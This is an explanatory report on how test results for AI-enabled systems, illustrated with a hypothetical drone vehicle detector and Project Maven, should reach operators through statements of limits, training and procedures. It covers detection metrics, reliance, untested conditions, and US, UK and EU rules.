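# How test and evaluation results feed into operator training and procedures for AI-enabled systems

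## Testing, operators and procedures: the background

Test and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging that data against stated criteria. An AI-enabled system is equipment or software that uses an AI model for at least part of its work. Test results matter to the engineers who build such a system, the officials who buy it and its operators. Operators are the people who use the system, act on its output or supervise it while it works. They need to know where it works, where it fails and where nobody has tested it. They learn this mainly through training and procedures, the written rules for what operators do and when. Armed forces call these rules standard operating procedures, or tactics, techniques and procedures.

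In a hypothetical case, a drone circles over a road and sends back video. An AI model, the detector, searches the video and flags anything it classifies as a vehicle. For each flag, an analyst decides whether to dismiss it, watch for longer, ask for a second sensor, or report a vehicle to the commander. The detector can miss vehicles, so the analyst also has to decide how far to trust the absence of flags.

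Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing imagery with AI, started with much the same product. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Maven's first algorithm searched video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, and a week into combat trials it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second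 review. On this account, the software correctly flagged a vehicle, but humans had to judge whether the people inside were fighters.

The volume of such output has grown a great deal since. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. At that pace nobody can investigate each output from scratch, so operators depend more on what they already know about the system's weaknesses.

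### Who tests, and when

The company that builds the detector tests it first, and does so repeatedly. It sets aside video in which people have marked every vehicle, runs the detector on it and counts the hits and misses. These results come quickly, but the developer has seen the video and could tune the detector to it, even without bad intent. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI, therefore provides for a further set of test data that developers never receive and that includes examples unlike those in the original data.

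Government testers in the United States have traditionally divided their work into developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, and operational testing, which checks whether typical users can do their job with it in realistic conditions. For aircraft, the two phases did not overlap, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). A system that failed developmental testing went back to its engineers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. A system that passed both went to the units, and testing ended after some further development, which often lasted years.

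For the detector, a developmental test might measure how many vehicles it finds at different altitudes. An operational test would put an ordinary analyst in front of the real screen, late in a shift, with other work to do. This tests the operator's preparation as well as the software. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testers look at whether users can predict what the system will do, whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and whether their instructions and resources are adequate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises using representative users to judge the quality of training, and excluding engineers, contractors and "golden" crews from that assessment. A hand-picked crew may cope with a weakness that other operators could not.

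Testing continues after fielding, when units start to use the system. Testers compare the detector's flags with what turned out to be on the road, watch for changes in the incoming video and repeat earlier tests when the software changes. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, even a dirty camera lens can make an AI component less effective.

Some AI tools skip much of this sequence. The National Academies cite Maven, whose capabilities the Air Force added to major programmes already in service, outside the usual acquisition process. Their committee also concluded that the old approach, which clearly separates developmental from operational testing, fails for AI.

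### What the tests count

Suppose that testers cut a stretch of clear-weather video into 1,000 short clips. People have checked every clip, and 100 of them contain a vehicle. The detector then produces these results:

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clip with a vehicle (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Clip without a vehicle (900) | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty clips that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 125, or 64 per cent.

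Accuracy, the share of all clips that the detector got right, is 93.5 per cent, but a broken detector that never raised a flag would still score 90 per cent on the same video. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always forecasts no attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless. The 80 per cent figure from Maven's first trials is also limited, because an analyst cannot tell from it alone whether the errors were mostly missed vehicles or mostly false alarms.

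Precision also depends on how often vehicles appear where the detector is used. If the same software ran on an emptier road, where only 10 clips in 1,000 contain a vehicle, and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would find 8 vehicles and raise about 50 false alarms. Its precision would fall to roughly 14 per cent. An analyst who learned on the busy road that most flags are right would be wrong about most of them on the emptier one.

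Developers can usually raise recall by making the detector flag weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. The best balance depends on the task. A unit guarding a convoy may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one vehicle, while an analyst watching six video feeds may stop looking at the flags if most of them are wrong.

These figures don't measure what the analyst does with the output. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, such as reporting a flagged shadow as a truck, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. An analyst who accepts all 125 flags above over-relies 45 times, and one who dismisses them all under-relies 80 times. To do better than either, the analyst needs some way to tell correct flags from false ones. Reporting a road as clear because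 the detector raised no flag is also over-reliance if a vehicle is there.

Reliance matters more here than trust, although many writers speak of trust. Trust is an attitude, whereas a tester can count how often operators rely on a system. The Department of Defense guidebook treats over-trust (automation bias) and under-trust (algorithm aversion) as well-studied tendencies that vary between people and in the same person over time. Its two remedies are training users and restricting who may become one. Newer systems may encourage over-reliance more strongly. An analyst shown a box on a video frame still looks at the footage, but generative models write fluent recommendations with precise coordinates, and Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer to them too much.

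### The path of a finding

A test result changes what an analyst does only after several people have passed it on. The full path runs as follows:

1. Testers record a result together with the conditions in which they obtained it. The range of settings, inputs and uses for which such evidence exists makes up the tested conditions.
2. They turn it into a statement of limits, a short account written for operators of what the system does well, what it does badly and what nobody has tested.
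3. Instructors build training content from that statement. Part of it belongs in onboarding, the training before first use that shows an operator where a particular system succeeds and fails.
4. Commanders or managers write a procedure that tells operators what to do when a limit applies.
5. Operators use the system.
6. They file field reports, which are records of an error, a near miss, an override or a surprise in real use.
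7. Testers choose new tests in the light of those reports. An organisation can also name in advance the changes or events that require new testing and a review of training and procedures. Such an event is a re-test trigger.

Fog is a likely subject for a finding. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions*, note that fog, rain and snow degrade the images on which object detectors work, and that earlier research found significant losses of performance. Suppose testers run the detector on foggy video and it misses many vehicles of a kind it finds in clear air. The statement of limits warns of missed vehicles in fog and adds that nobody has tested the detector in snow. An instructor has new analysts mark the vehicles in foggy clips by eye, then shows them which ones the detector missed, so that they learn that a lack of detections in fog is weak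 evidence that a road is clear. The procedure requires analysts to search foggy video themselves and never to report a road as clear on the detector's output alone. Some weeks later an analyst notices that the detector also misses vehicles in the dust behind a convoy, and files a report. Testers collect dusty video and run a new test, and the new finding is added to the statement of limits, the training and the procedure.

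The finding can get lost at each hand-over. If the testers combine the results from the foggy clips with the rest into one overall score, later readers can't tell how the system performed in fog. If the warning reaches the instructors but not the people who write procedures, the analysts will know about the weakness but still have no time set aside for searching by eye.

### Why AI makes the path harder

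Conventional equipment also has a path from testing to training. Pilots, for example, train on limits found in flight tests. With AI the path is harder to follow from the start, because nobody wrote down rules for the detector's behaviour. Engineers can trace what ordinary software does to rules that a programmer chose. A machine-learning model instead learns its procedure from many examples, with corrections when it gets them wrong. In computer vision, the result can be hundreds of millions of numerical parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning. The detector has no line of code about fog that a tester could read. If it fails in fog, one likely reason is that its examples included little fog. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a companion chapter to their account of Air Force testing, treats coverage of such conditions as the hardest property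 of a data set to manage.

Knowing the design therefore gives little warning of where a system will fail. The Department of Defense guidebook contrasts this with aircraft, whose limits engineers can state as ranges of altitude and speed and a list of permitted weather. Inside those limits an aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. In most cases, no comparable theory exists for machine learning. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and performance can be poor in scattered patches throughout the range of normal use. According to the guidebook, these patches are difficult to find and to describe concisely to operators and decision makers.

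The second difficulty directly affects training, because testers could establish when a detector fails and still have trouble putting it into a sentence that an analyst could remember and use. Fog is an easy case, because analysts can see it and already have a word for it. A harder case would be a detector that misses pale vehicles on gravel at one camera angle, and only after a software update has changed how the drone compresses its video.

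Testers cannot try a complicated system under every condition. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a short Department of Defense web page, explains that comprehensive testing of such a system is feasible only if testers can infer its behaviour between and beyond the points they tested. If behaviour changes abruptly between conditions, good results in light fog and heavy fog do not guarantee a good result in moderate fog. The National Academies regard it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their original data and behave in unanticipated ways. A statement of limits therefore needs an entry for what nobody has tested, and operators need some preparation for failures that testers have not seen.

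Systems and their operating conditions can also change after fielding. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish narrow systems, which do one task and stay fixed, from generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. The detector is a narrow system, but even a fixed detector can lose performance when conditions change, for example when an opponent learns to drape vehicles in netting or the unit moves from desert to forest. Testers call this decline drift. The newest general models pose a different difficulty because new versions arrive so quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release. The statement of limits, course and procedure for each new model would all have to be ready within that month. They argue that this haste defeats its own purpose, because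 operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it.

The word "training" causes confusion throughout the literature because it has two meanings. Developers use it for the process by which a model learns from examples, but it also means teaching the people who use the model. The National Academies use it both ways in a single chapter. They describe training, use and retraining as the stages of a model's life, and a few pages later they say that humans need a different approach to training if they are to work with "smart" machines. From here on, "training" without a qualifier means teaching people, and "model training" or "retraining" means work on the model.

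Changes to an AI-enabled system can also make operator training out of date. An organisation that learns its detector misses vehicles in foggy video can teach its analysts to search that video by eye, have the developer retrain the model on more of it, or do both. But retraining produces a new version, which the old findings no longer describe reliably. The new detector may find vehicles in fog but miss some at dusk that the old one caught. Until someone tests the new version and revises the training, analysts will go on searching foggy video by eye, perhaps unnecessarily, and relying on the detector at dusk.

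## What official rules require

A loose rule requires an organisation to test its system and train its operators, but doesn't require the training to be based on the test results. A tight rule does, and it also names someone who must pass the results on. In the fog example, a unit would satisfy a loose rule if testers had measured the detector's misses in fog and every analyst had completed a course, even if the course never mentioned fog.

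The American defence rules are mostly loose, although a military service would struggle to satisfy parts of them without using test results. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to include test results in the instructions that users receive, but it does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes.

### The US directive on weapons

The main American rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version. The department now also uses the name Department of War, a secondary designation according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

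The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and suggest them. The directive covers both, but excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It would therefore cover a detector on an armed drone that suggests targets to an operator, but not the same detector on an unarmed surveillance drone.

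That boundary matters more as software takes over the work between detecting a target and striking it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that software able to select and engage targets on its own should count as an autonomous weapon system, even if it runs far from any munition. It says people still read the definition as covering only drones and missiles. A wider reading would extend the directive's training requirements to people who supervise such software.

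For the weapons it covers, the Department of Defense directive requires each military service to certify its operators' training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The service must also establish and periodically review training and procedures so that operators and commanders understand the system's capabilities and limitations "under realistic operational conditions", including when an enemy tries to defeat it.

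The services also have to test these weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This testing supports training, since a service could hardly teach how a weapon performs in realistic conditions without having tried it in them. But the directive does not require instructors to use the results, so a service could base its course on the manufacturer's claims and still certify everyone who completed it. The directive also does not specify how often "periodically" is or how to measure operators' understanding.

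Commanders have a firmer duty. They must use a system consistently with its testing, as well as with its design, certification, operator training and procedures. If an armed drone had been tested only over desert, a commander who sent it over forest would struggle to show that this was consistent with the testing. The tested conditions therefore directly limit operations, but only if the commander knows what those conditions were. The directive requires no document, such as a statement of limits, that would list them.

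Autonomous weapons face an additional check before fielding. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it to understand the system's limits. They must also verify that the training, procedures and interface have been shown to allow people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The natural way to show this is to test the training itself, since a syllabus alone would be poor evidence. In such a test, ordinary operators who have taken the usual course would use the weapon under realistic conditions.

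This check has several gaps. An earlier review, before formal development begins, covers plans for testing but not for training, so instructors may start late. Semi-autonomous weapons need neither review, and neither do some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that protect a base by shooting down incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. The services must still train operators and review the training in all these cases, but the three officials do not verify that they have done so.

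Testing and training also belong to different offices. Under the Department of Defense directive, the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness sets policy on training for these weapons, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational testing. The working group that supports the senior reviewers has a member from the testing office but none from Personnel and Readiness. The services themselves must test the weapons, write the procedures and train the operators. Each service can decide how its testers pass findings to its instructors.

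The directive is more specific about when to retest. If a system changes after initial operational testing, it must be tested again to confirm that the changes have not weakened critical safety features and to identify any new operating states, such as a mode added by a software update. The services must also monitor for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing. No equivalent duty covers training, so an update could trigger a new test while the training course stayed the same until its periodic review. The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data, and faster reprogramming may make operators' knowledge go out of date sooner.

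### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Even a yearly review may be slow for this technology. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a new policy could be outdated six months later.

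Commentators were still debating the content of the update in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions without replacing them. Any revision since then could change the duties above, so a unit that must comply should check for a later version before relying on the 2023 wording.

The memorandum gives little reason to expect a tighter connection between tests and training. In separate paragraphs, it requires a curriculum on AI for national security staff and standard methods for testing AI, both within 120 days, but it does not require the curriculum to draw on test results. The curriculum is also general. It is meant to teach staff to use AI according to the rules and to keep them informed about what the most advanced AI can and cannot do, so an analyst could complete it without learning anything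 about the particular detector they use.

Yet the department holds that analyst responsible. A defence official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI tools. Holding operators responsible is fairer if they know what the testers know, but neither the memorandum nor the 2023 directive gives them a right to see the test results.

Congress was working on its own rules in the same months. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing and create a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Instructors could build lessons from these data if someone were responsible for passing them on. The House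 committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's passage through Congress uncertain.

### The US manual on testing AI

The detector on the unarmed drone falls under a different American rule, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of AI, which took effect in December 2024. The manual covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they are weapons. It focuses on supervised learning, the method used to train the detector, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled.

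The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The department intends to add them when methods for testing them mature. The manual therefore does not yet cover the kind of model that US Central Command used for targeting in Iran. An analyst might work on one screen with both a detector that the manual covers and a language model that it excludes.

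For the systems it does cover, the manual requires the test strategy to include model cards. A model card is a short document that sets out a model's intended uses and its measured performance in various conditions. It is meant to inform "stakeholders" about the model's capabilities and limitations, but the manual does not list instructors or operators as stakeholders. The card is also part of a planning document, so its first version will usually predate the operational test. If that test reveals the problem with fog, someone has to revise the card.

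Operational testers also judge users' instructions, so a tester could report that the detector's handbook doesn't mention fog, but the Department of Defense manual does not require anyone to correct it. Testers must document unexpected behaviour, and the test team must record the issues it discovers, with the stated aim of informing future test planning. Under these rules, the next team of testers would learn about a failure in fog, but the analysts would learn about it only if someone chose to tell them.

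The manual relies on two other documents for the rules on delivering test reports: Manual 5000.96 and Instruction 5000.98, which governs operational testing more generally. It does not separately require anyone to send results to the people who write the training.

In one provision, the manual expects developers and testers to use simulations that mix real equipment with virtual and computer-generated elements, and it lists user training as one purpose of those simulations. If testers had simulated a foggy road to measure the detector's misses, instructors could train analysts on the same simulation. The instructors would still need to know which scenarios had caused trouble.

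The manual also provides for testing after fielding. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new operational testing, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its environment. These criteria trigger a new test but not a review of the training course or the procedures, which operators also need. The manual may change soon, because NSPM-11 requires the department to bring all its relevant policies into line with the memorandum and to review them every year.

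### The British policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main policy on the subject, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It implements five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, two of which relate to testing and training.

The reliability principle requires a system to perform within acceptable limits, which the ministry must regularly review and test, particularly when the system learns or moves to a new setting. The understanding principle requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of the system and its output, and designers must build the means for this into the system. The ministry therefore needs evidence throughout a system's life, but the principles do not require operators' understanding to come from that evidence.

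JSP 936 requires senior officers in the main parts of the ministry to take responsibility for AI. These officers have the standing to make testers and instructors work together, but their title alone does not guarantee that this will happen.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it matters for police forces, hospitals and other civilian users. Unlike the defence rules, it specifies much of the process by which test results reach users.

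Article 4 covers all AI systems. Developers and the organisations that use their systems must take measures to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The measures should suit the staff's knowledge and the setting in which they will use the system. The rule is loose, and a general course on AI might satisfy much of it.

The tighter provisions apply to high-risk systems, which include many uses in policing, hiring and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in many medical devices. For example, if police use a facial recognition system to search for suspects in a crowd, Article 13 of the Act requires its developer to supply instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If tests show more false matches in poor light, the developer must include this in the instructions.

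Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the police force to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The force must also monitor the system in use and, where relevant, report back to the developer.

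Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary training but does not expressly require the course to cover the limits in the instructions, though a force that left them out would struggle to show that its training was adequate. The instructions also depend on what the developer tested. Article 13 requires them to cover known and foreseeable problems but does not explicitly require them to list untested conditions. A force whose cameras hang higher than those in the developer's tests might find nothing in the instructions about the difference.

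Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025. Under the original Act, most duties on high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed replacing Article 4's AI literacy duty on organisations with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Users therefore need to check the current version of the Act for these dates and for the wording of Article 4.

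### The rules compared

The table lists the duties in the 2023 text of the American directive, the 2024 text of the manual and the original text of the EU Act.

| Rule | What organisations must test | What operators must learn | Who must connect the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (US weapons) | The weapon in realistic conditions, and again after changes; for some autonomous weapons, officials also verify that the training works | Capabilities, limitations and procedures | Nobody by name; each service has both duties |
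| Manual 5000.101 (US AI-enabled systems, except generative AI and reinforcement learning) | The model, the whole system, its use by people and the instructions they receive | No training duty of its own | Nobody; the test team records issues for future test planning |
| JSP 936 and its principles (UK defence) | Reliability, throughout the system's life | An appropriate understanding of the system and its output | Nobody by name in the principles; senior officers are responsible for AI overall |
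| EU AI Act (civilian high-risk systems) | Accuracy and robustness, among other properties | Enough to oversee the system competently | The developer, who puts test results into the instructions; the user organisation must follow them and train its overseers |

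## Turning test results into limits an operator can use

A developer can state a system's accuracy, as the EU AI Act requires, and still leave users with little to act on. Suppose the developer has improved the vehicle detector, and testers run the new version on 1,000 daytime scenes that each contain one vehicle. It finds 940 of them, a recall of 94 per cent. The testers noted the weather in every scene, so they can also split the result:

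| Weather | Vehicles | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% |
| Fog | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 94% |

An analyst who learned only the overall figure would expect the detector to miss 6 of every 100 vehicles in fog, when it actually misses 33. In clear weather, the analyst would be slightly too cautious, because the detector misses only 3 in 100.

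Only a tenth of the scenes are foggy, but they contain more than half of the missed vehicles. Suppose an analyst has time to search one scene in ten by eye. A random selection of scenes will contain about 6 of the 60 missed vehicles, while the foggy scenes will contain 33. An instructor who has only the overall score cannot teach analysts where to look, and can only recommend the same caution for every scene.

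The overall score also depends on the weather in the test set. On a coast where half the scenes are foggy, the same detector would find about 82 per cent of vehicles. If the testers had included only 10 foggy scenes in 1,000, the same software would have scored almost 97 per cent. Comparisons between versions can mislead in the same way. A later version that found 891 of the 900 vehicles in clear weather and 55 of the 100 in fog would score slightly higher overall, at 94.6 per cent, but would be worse for analysts working in fog.

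A requirement can hide the problem too. If the contract required 90 per cent recall, the detector would pass, and nobody would have to check its recall in fog separately. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (2015) reported several cases in which adequate testing had to go beyond the narrow definitions in the services' requirements. The director also argued that describing performance under different conditions and threats helps developers find and fix problems quickly, if someone uses the information. Instructors need the same breakdown because some of those problems will remain when operators receive the system.

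### How far to break a result down

Splitting the test results by weather leaves fewer scenes in each group, which makes each figure less certain. The detector found 67 of 100 vehicles in fog, but another 100 foggy scenes would probably give a slightly different number. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of true recalls that fit the result reasonably well. The range is about 57 to 75 per cent for fog and about 96 to 98 per cent for clear weather. The ranges are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the testers had tried only 10 foggy scenes and the detector had found 7 vehicles, the range would have been about 40 to 89 per cent, which is too wide to use in operator training.

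Testers who split the data many ways will find some weaknesses that do not exist. Suppose a detector has a recall of 94 per cent under all conditions. If testers divide 400 vehicles into 20 groups of 20, there is about a 91 per cent chance that at least one group will contain three or more misses, and so score 85 per cent or lower. A poor score in one small group is therefore a reason to collect new scenes of that kind and test again. An instructor who taught it as a weakness before the retest might lead analysts to distrust the detector where it works well.

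Conditions can also interact, so a detector that copes with light fog and with dusk might still fail in light fog at dusk. Five conditions with three settings each make 243 combinations, so 1,000 vehicles spread evenly would leave about four in each. But about 111 vehicles would share any given pair of settings for two conditions, which is enough to reveal a large weakness. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing mentions combinatorial testing, a family of methods for covering such interactions systematically. It also suggests judging a test set partly by whether it contains the combinations that occur in the real operating environment.

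This is possible only if someone records the conditions when collecting the data. For reasons like this, the manual requires documentation of the context of test data. If nobody noted the weather, testers would have to go back and label it in 1,000 scenes.

A breakdown is most useful to operators when they can recognise the groups while they work. Analysts can see fog, but they can't see how strongly the drone has compressed its video, so a finding about compression would help them only if the screen displayed the compression level. Otherwise, the finding is mainly for the engineers. Describable sets of cases in which a system fails more often are called error regions. Experiments on teaching people to recognise them show how much the choice of description can matter.

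### What a flag means on a particular road

Recall measures how often the system flags a vehicle that is present. An analyst at the screen must instead judge from a flag, or the lack of one, whether a vehicle is there. How likely that is depends on how common vehicles are, as the earlier example of an emptier road showed.

Suppose the testers also ran the detector on 1,000 clear-weather scenes without a vehicle, and it flagged 50 of them, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If *p* is the share of scenes that contain a vehicle, then:

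precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*))

With the overall recall of 94 per cent, 1,000 scenes from a busy road and 1,000 from a quiet one would look like this:

| | Busy road | Quiet road |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a vehicle | 500 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 470 | about 19 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | about 95% | about 28% |

Testers cannot give one precision figure that holds for every unit, because they do not know how busy each unit's road will be. They can instead supply the recall and the false-alarm rate, or a short table like this one, in which each unit can find the column closest to its own road. This assumes that the two rates stay the same from road to road. If the quiet road runs past boulders that resemble trucks, the false-alarm rate will rise and the table will overstate precision.

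By the same arithmetic, fog makes a missing flag much less reliable but barely affects the reliability of a flag. On a busy road in clear weather, about 3 per cent of the scenes without a flag contain a vehicle. If the false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent in fog, that share rises to about 26 per cent, while precision hardly changes, at about 93 per cent. On those figures, analysts would do better to keep trusting flags in fog but stop treating an unflagged road as clear. That guidance is more useful than a general warning that the detector is unreliable in fog, which might lead analysts to dismiss good flags.

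The testers know that the detector misses vehicles in fog, but the lesson also depends on their assumption that its flags remain reliable there. They measured false alarms only in clear weather.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose testers try the detector on 60 vehicles in rain, on separate days and roads, and it finds them all. Analysts still shouldn't be told that the detector never misses vehicles in rain, because one that misses 1 vehicle in 20 would have about a 5% chance of finding all 60.

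If the true miss rate is *f*, the chance of finding every vehicle in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5 per cent and 60 trials, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Testers conventionally rule out a miss rate if it would produce a result this good less than 5 per cent of the time. A perfect score in 60 trials therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate limit for any perfect score. By that rule, testers need about 300 trials without a miss to rule out rates above 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1 per cent.

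The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty clips of the same three trucks on one wet morning provide much less evidence than clips of 60 vehicles on different days, because whatever made one clip easy probably made the others easy too. Operators rarely see how the trials were arranged, so the testers have to allow for any dependence between trials before they pass on a figure.

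It is especially easy to read too much into a perfect score from a small sample. If the testers filmed only 10 vehicles in snow and the detector found all 10, it could still miss about a quarter of vehicles in snow.

### Tested and works, tested and fails, not tested

To turn these results into advice, someone has to decide what counts as working. Suppose the unit needs the detector to find at least 90 per cent of vehicles, and wants 95 per cent confidence that it does. The results so far then sort as follows:

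| Condition | Result | What operators should hear |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 873 of 900 found | Tested and works |
| Rain | 60 of 60 found | Tested and works |
| Fog | 67 of 100 found | Tested and fails |
| Snow | 10 of 10 found | Not tested enough to say |
| Dust, night | No data | Not tested |

Snow belongs with the untested conditions despite its perfect score, because the test included too few vehicles. Even with no misses, the detector would need to find at least 29 vehicles to meet the unit's standard. That standard should be set before the results arrive, because a programme under pressure could otherwise lower it until the detector's results in fog met it.

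Operators need to distinguish conditions where the detector failed testing from conditions where it was not tested, because each requires different checks. In fog, where it failed, analysts know which error to expect and can search the video themselves. In dust, where it was not tested, the detector may miss vehicles, raise false alarms or work well, so analysts need to check both its flags and the unflagged video. Their reports from dust are also more useful to testers because they are the first evidence of how the detector performs there.

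If a document leaves out untested conditions, readers can easily assume that those conditions pose no problem. Listing them takes some work because testers' records cover only what they tried. The Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to define the full operational space, which is the range of conditions the system may meet, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for the system's performance across that space. Once testers have listed these conditions, they can mark every one for which they have no data.

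Some conditions fall between the categories. Suppose the testers' notes show that all 100 foggy scenes came from dense fog, in which the edges of the road were barely visible, and an analyst now has video of light fog. The tests did not measure recall in light fog. The analyst might guess that it lies between 67 and 97 per cent, because light fog obscures the picture less. That might be a reasonable guess for a simple camera, and it may well be right here.

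The guess can't replace a test, because a model can be sensitive to small changes in its input, as the Department of Defense guidebook warns. For instance, the developer might have trained the model on plenty of dense fog but no light fog. Light fog might also leave blurred rocks and bushes visible that dense fog would mostly hide, and the detector could flag them as vehicles. Recall measured in dense fog would not reveal these false alarms.

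Light fog therefore counts as not tested. The unit can still treat it like dense fog until someone tests it, because searching some video unnecessarily is better than missing a vehicle. The document should present this as a precaution and should not imply that the detector is known to fail in light fog. If the testers had instead tried only light fog and the detector had done well, the unit could not assume that it would also do well in dense fog.

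Testers could determine whether the detector meets the unit's standard of 90 per cent in light fog with a modest number of new scenes, though the first set might not be enough. If the detector found all 60 vehicles, it would meet the standard. If it found 53, the interval would run from about 78 to 94 per cent. That range includes 90 per cent, so light fog would remain undecided until the testers collected more scenes.

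### The documents that carry findings

Several kinds of document already report test results to people outside the test team. Most are written for engineers or officials, and an analyst would need someone to explain them.

The best known is the model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) to disclose how developers built a model, what they assumed and how well it performs for different groups of people. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists some of the card's nine sections. The factors section covers groups of people, instruments and the environment, and the quantitative analyses section breaks performance down by each factor and by combinations of factors. The original paper included complete cards for two models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. A card of this kind for the vehicle detector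 would list fog as a factor and report the 67 per cent figure separately.

Many cards leave this out. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues note in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) that cards take a lot of work to write and that developers often omit unintended uses and performance broken down by group. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It reports that most models with many downloads have cards, but the cards vary widely in how informative they are. US defence rules now require model cards in test strategies, but this alone does not ensure that a card will contain the figures an instructor needs.

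A model card covers only the model, so even a complete one would not show that the video link drops frames in bad weather or that the flags are hard to see on the analyst's screen. Other cards fill some of the gaps. *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), a set of slides from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that supports the Pentagon's testers, describes two. The data supplier provides a data card, which records the data's source, collection and labelling. An evaluation card records the methods and conditions of each model test and tracks the results. MITRE advises starting the cards early in a programme, updating them often and having the test team verify the data and model cards.

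A data card can help testers decide what to test, even though it contains no test results. If the detector's card shows that almost none of the training video came from foggy days, fog is an obvious condition to test. If the testers then tested only in dense fog, they would record that on the evaluation card. An analyst may never see either card, so someone has to add that detail to the operators' material.

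Britain's Defence AI Centre supplements model cards with a system card. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the centre's handbook for people who develop AI for the armed forces. According to the handbook, model cards alone show too little about risk and context, so the system card provides a single reference for the risks of the whole system and its environment. The handbook also includes training managers among the people who create the right conditions for AI. But Whittaker describes the cards mainly as tools for tracking, reusing and assuring systems, so they are more useful as background reading for an instructor than as class material.

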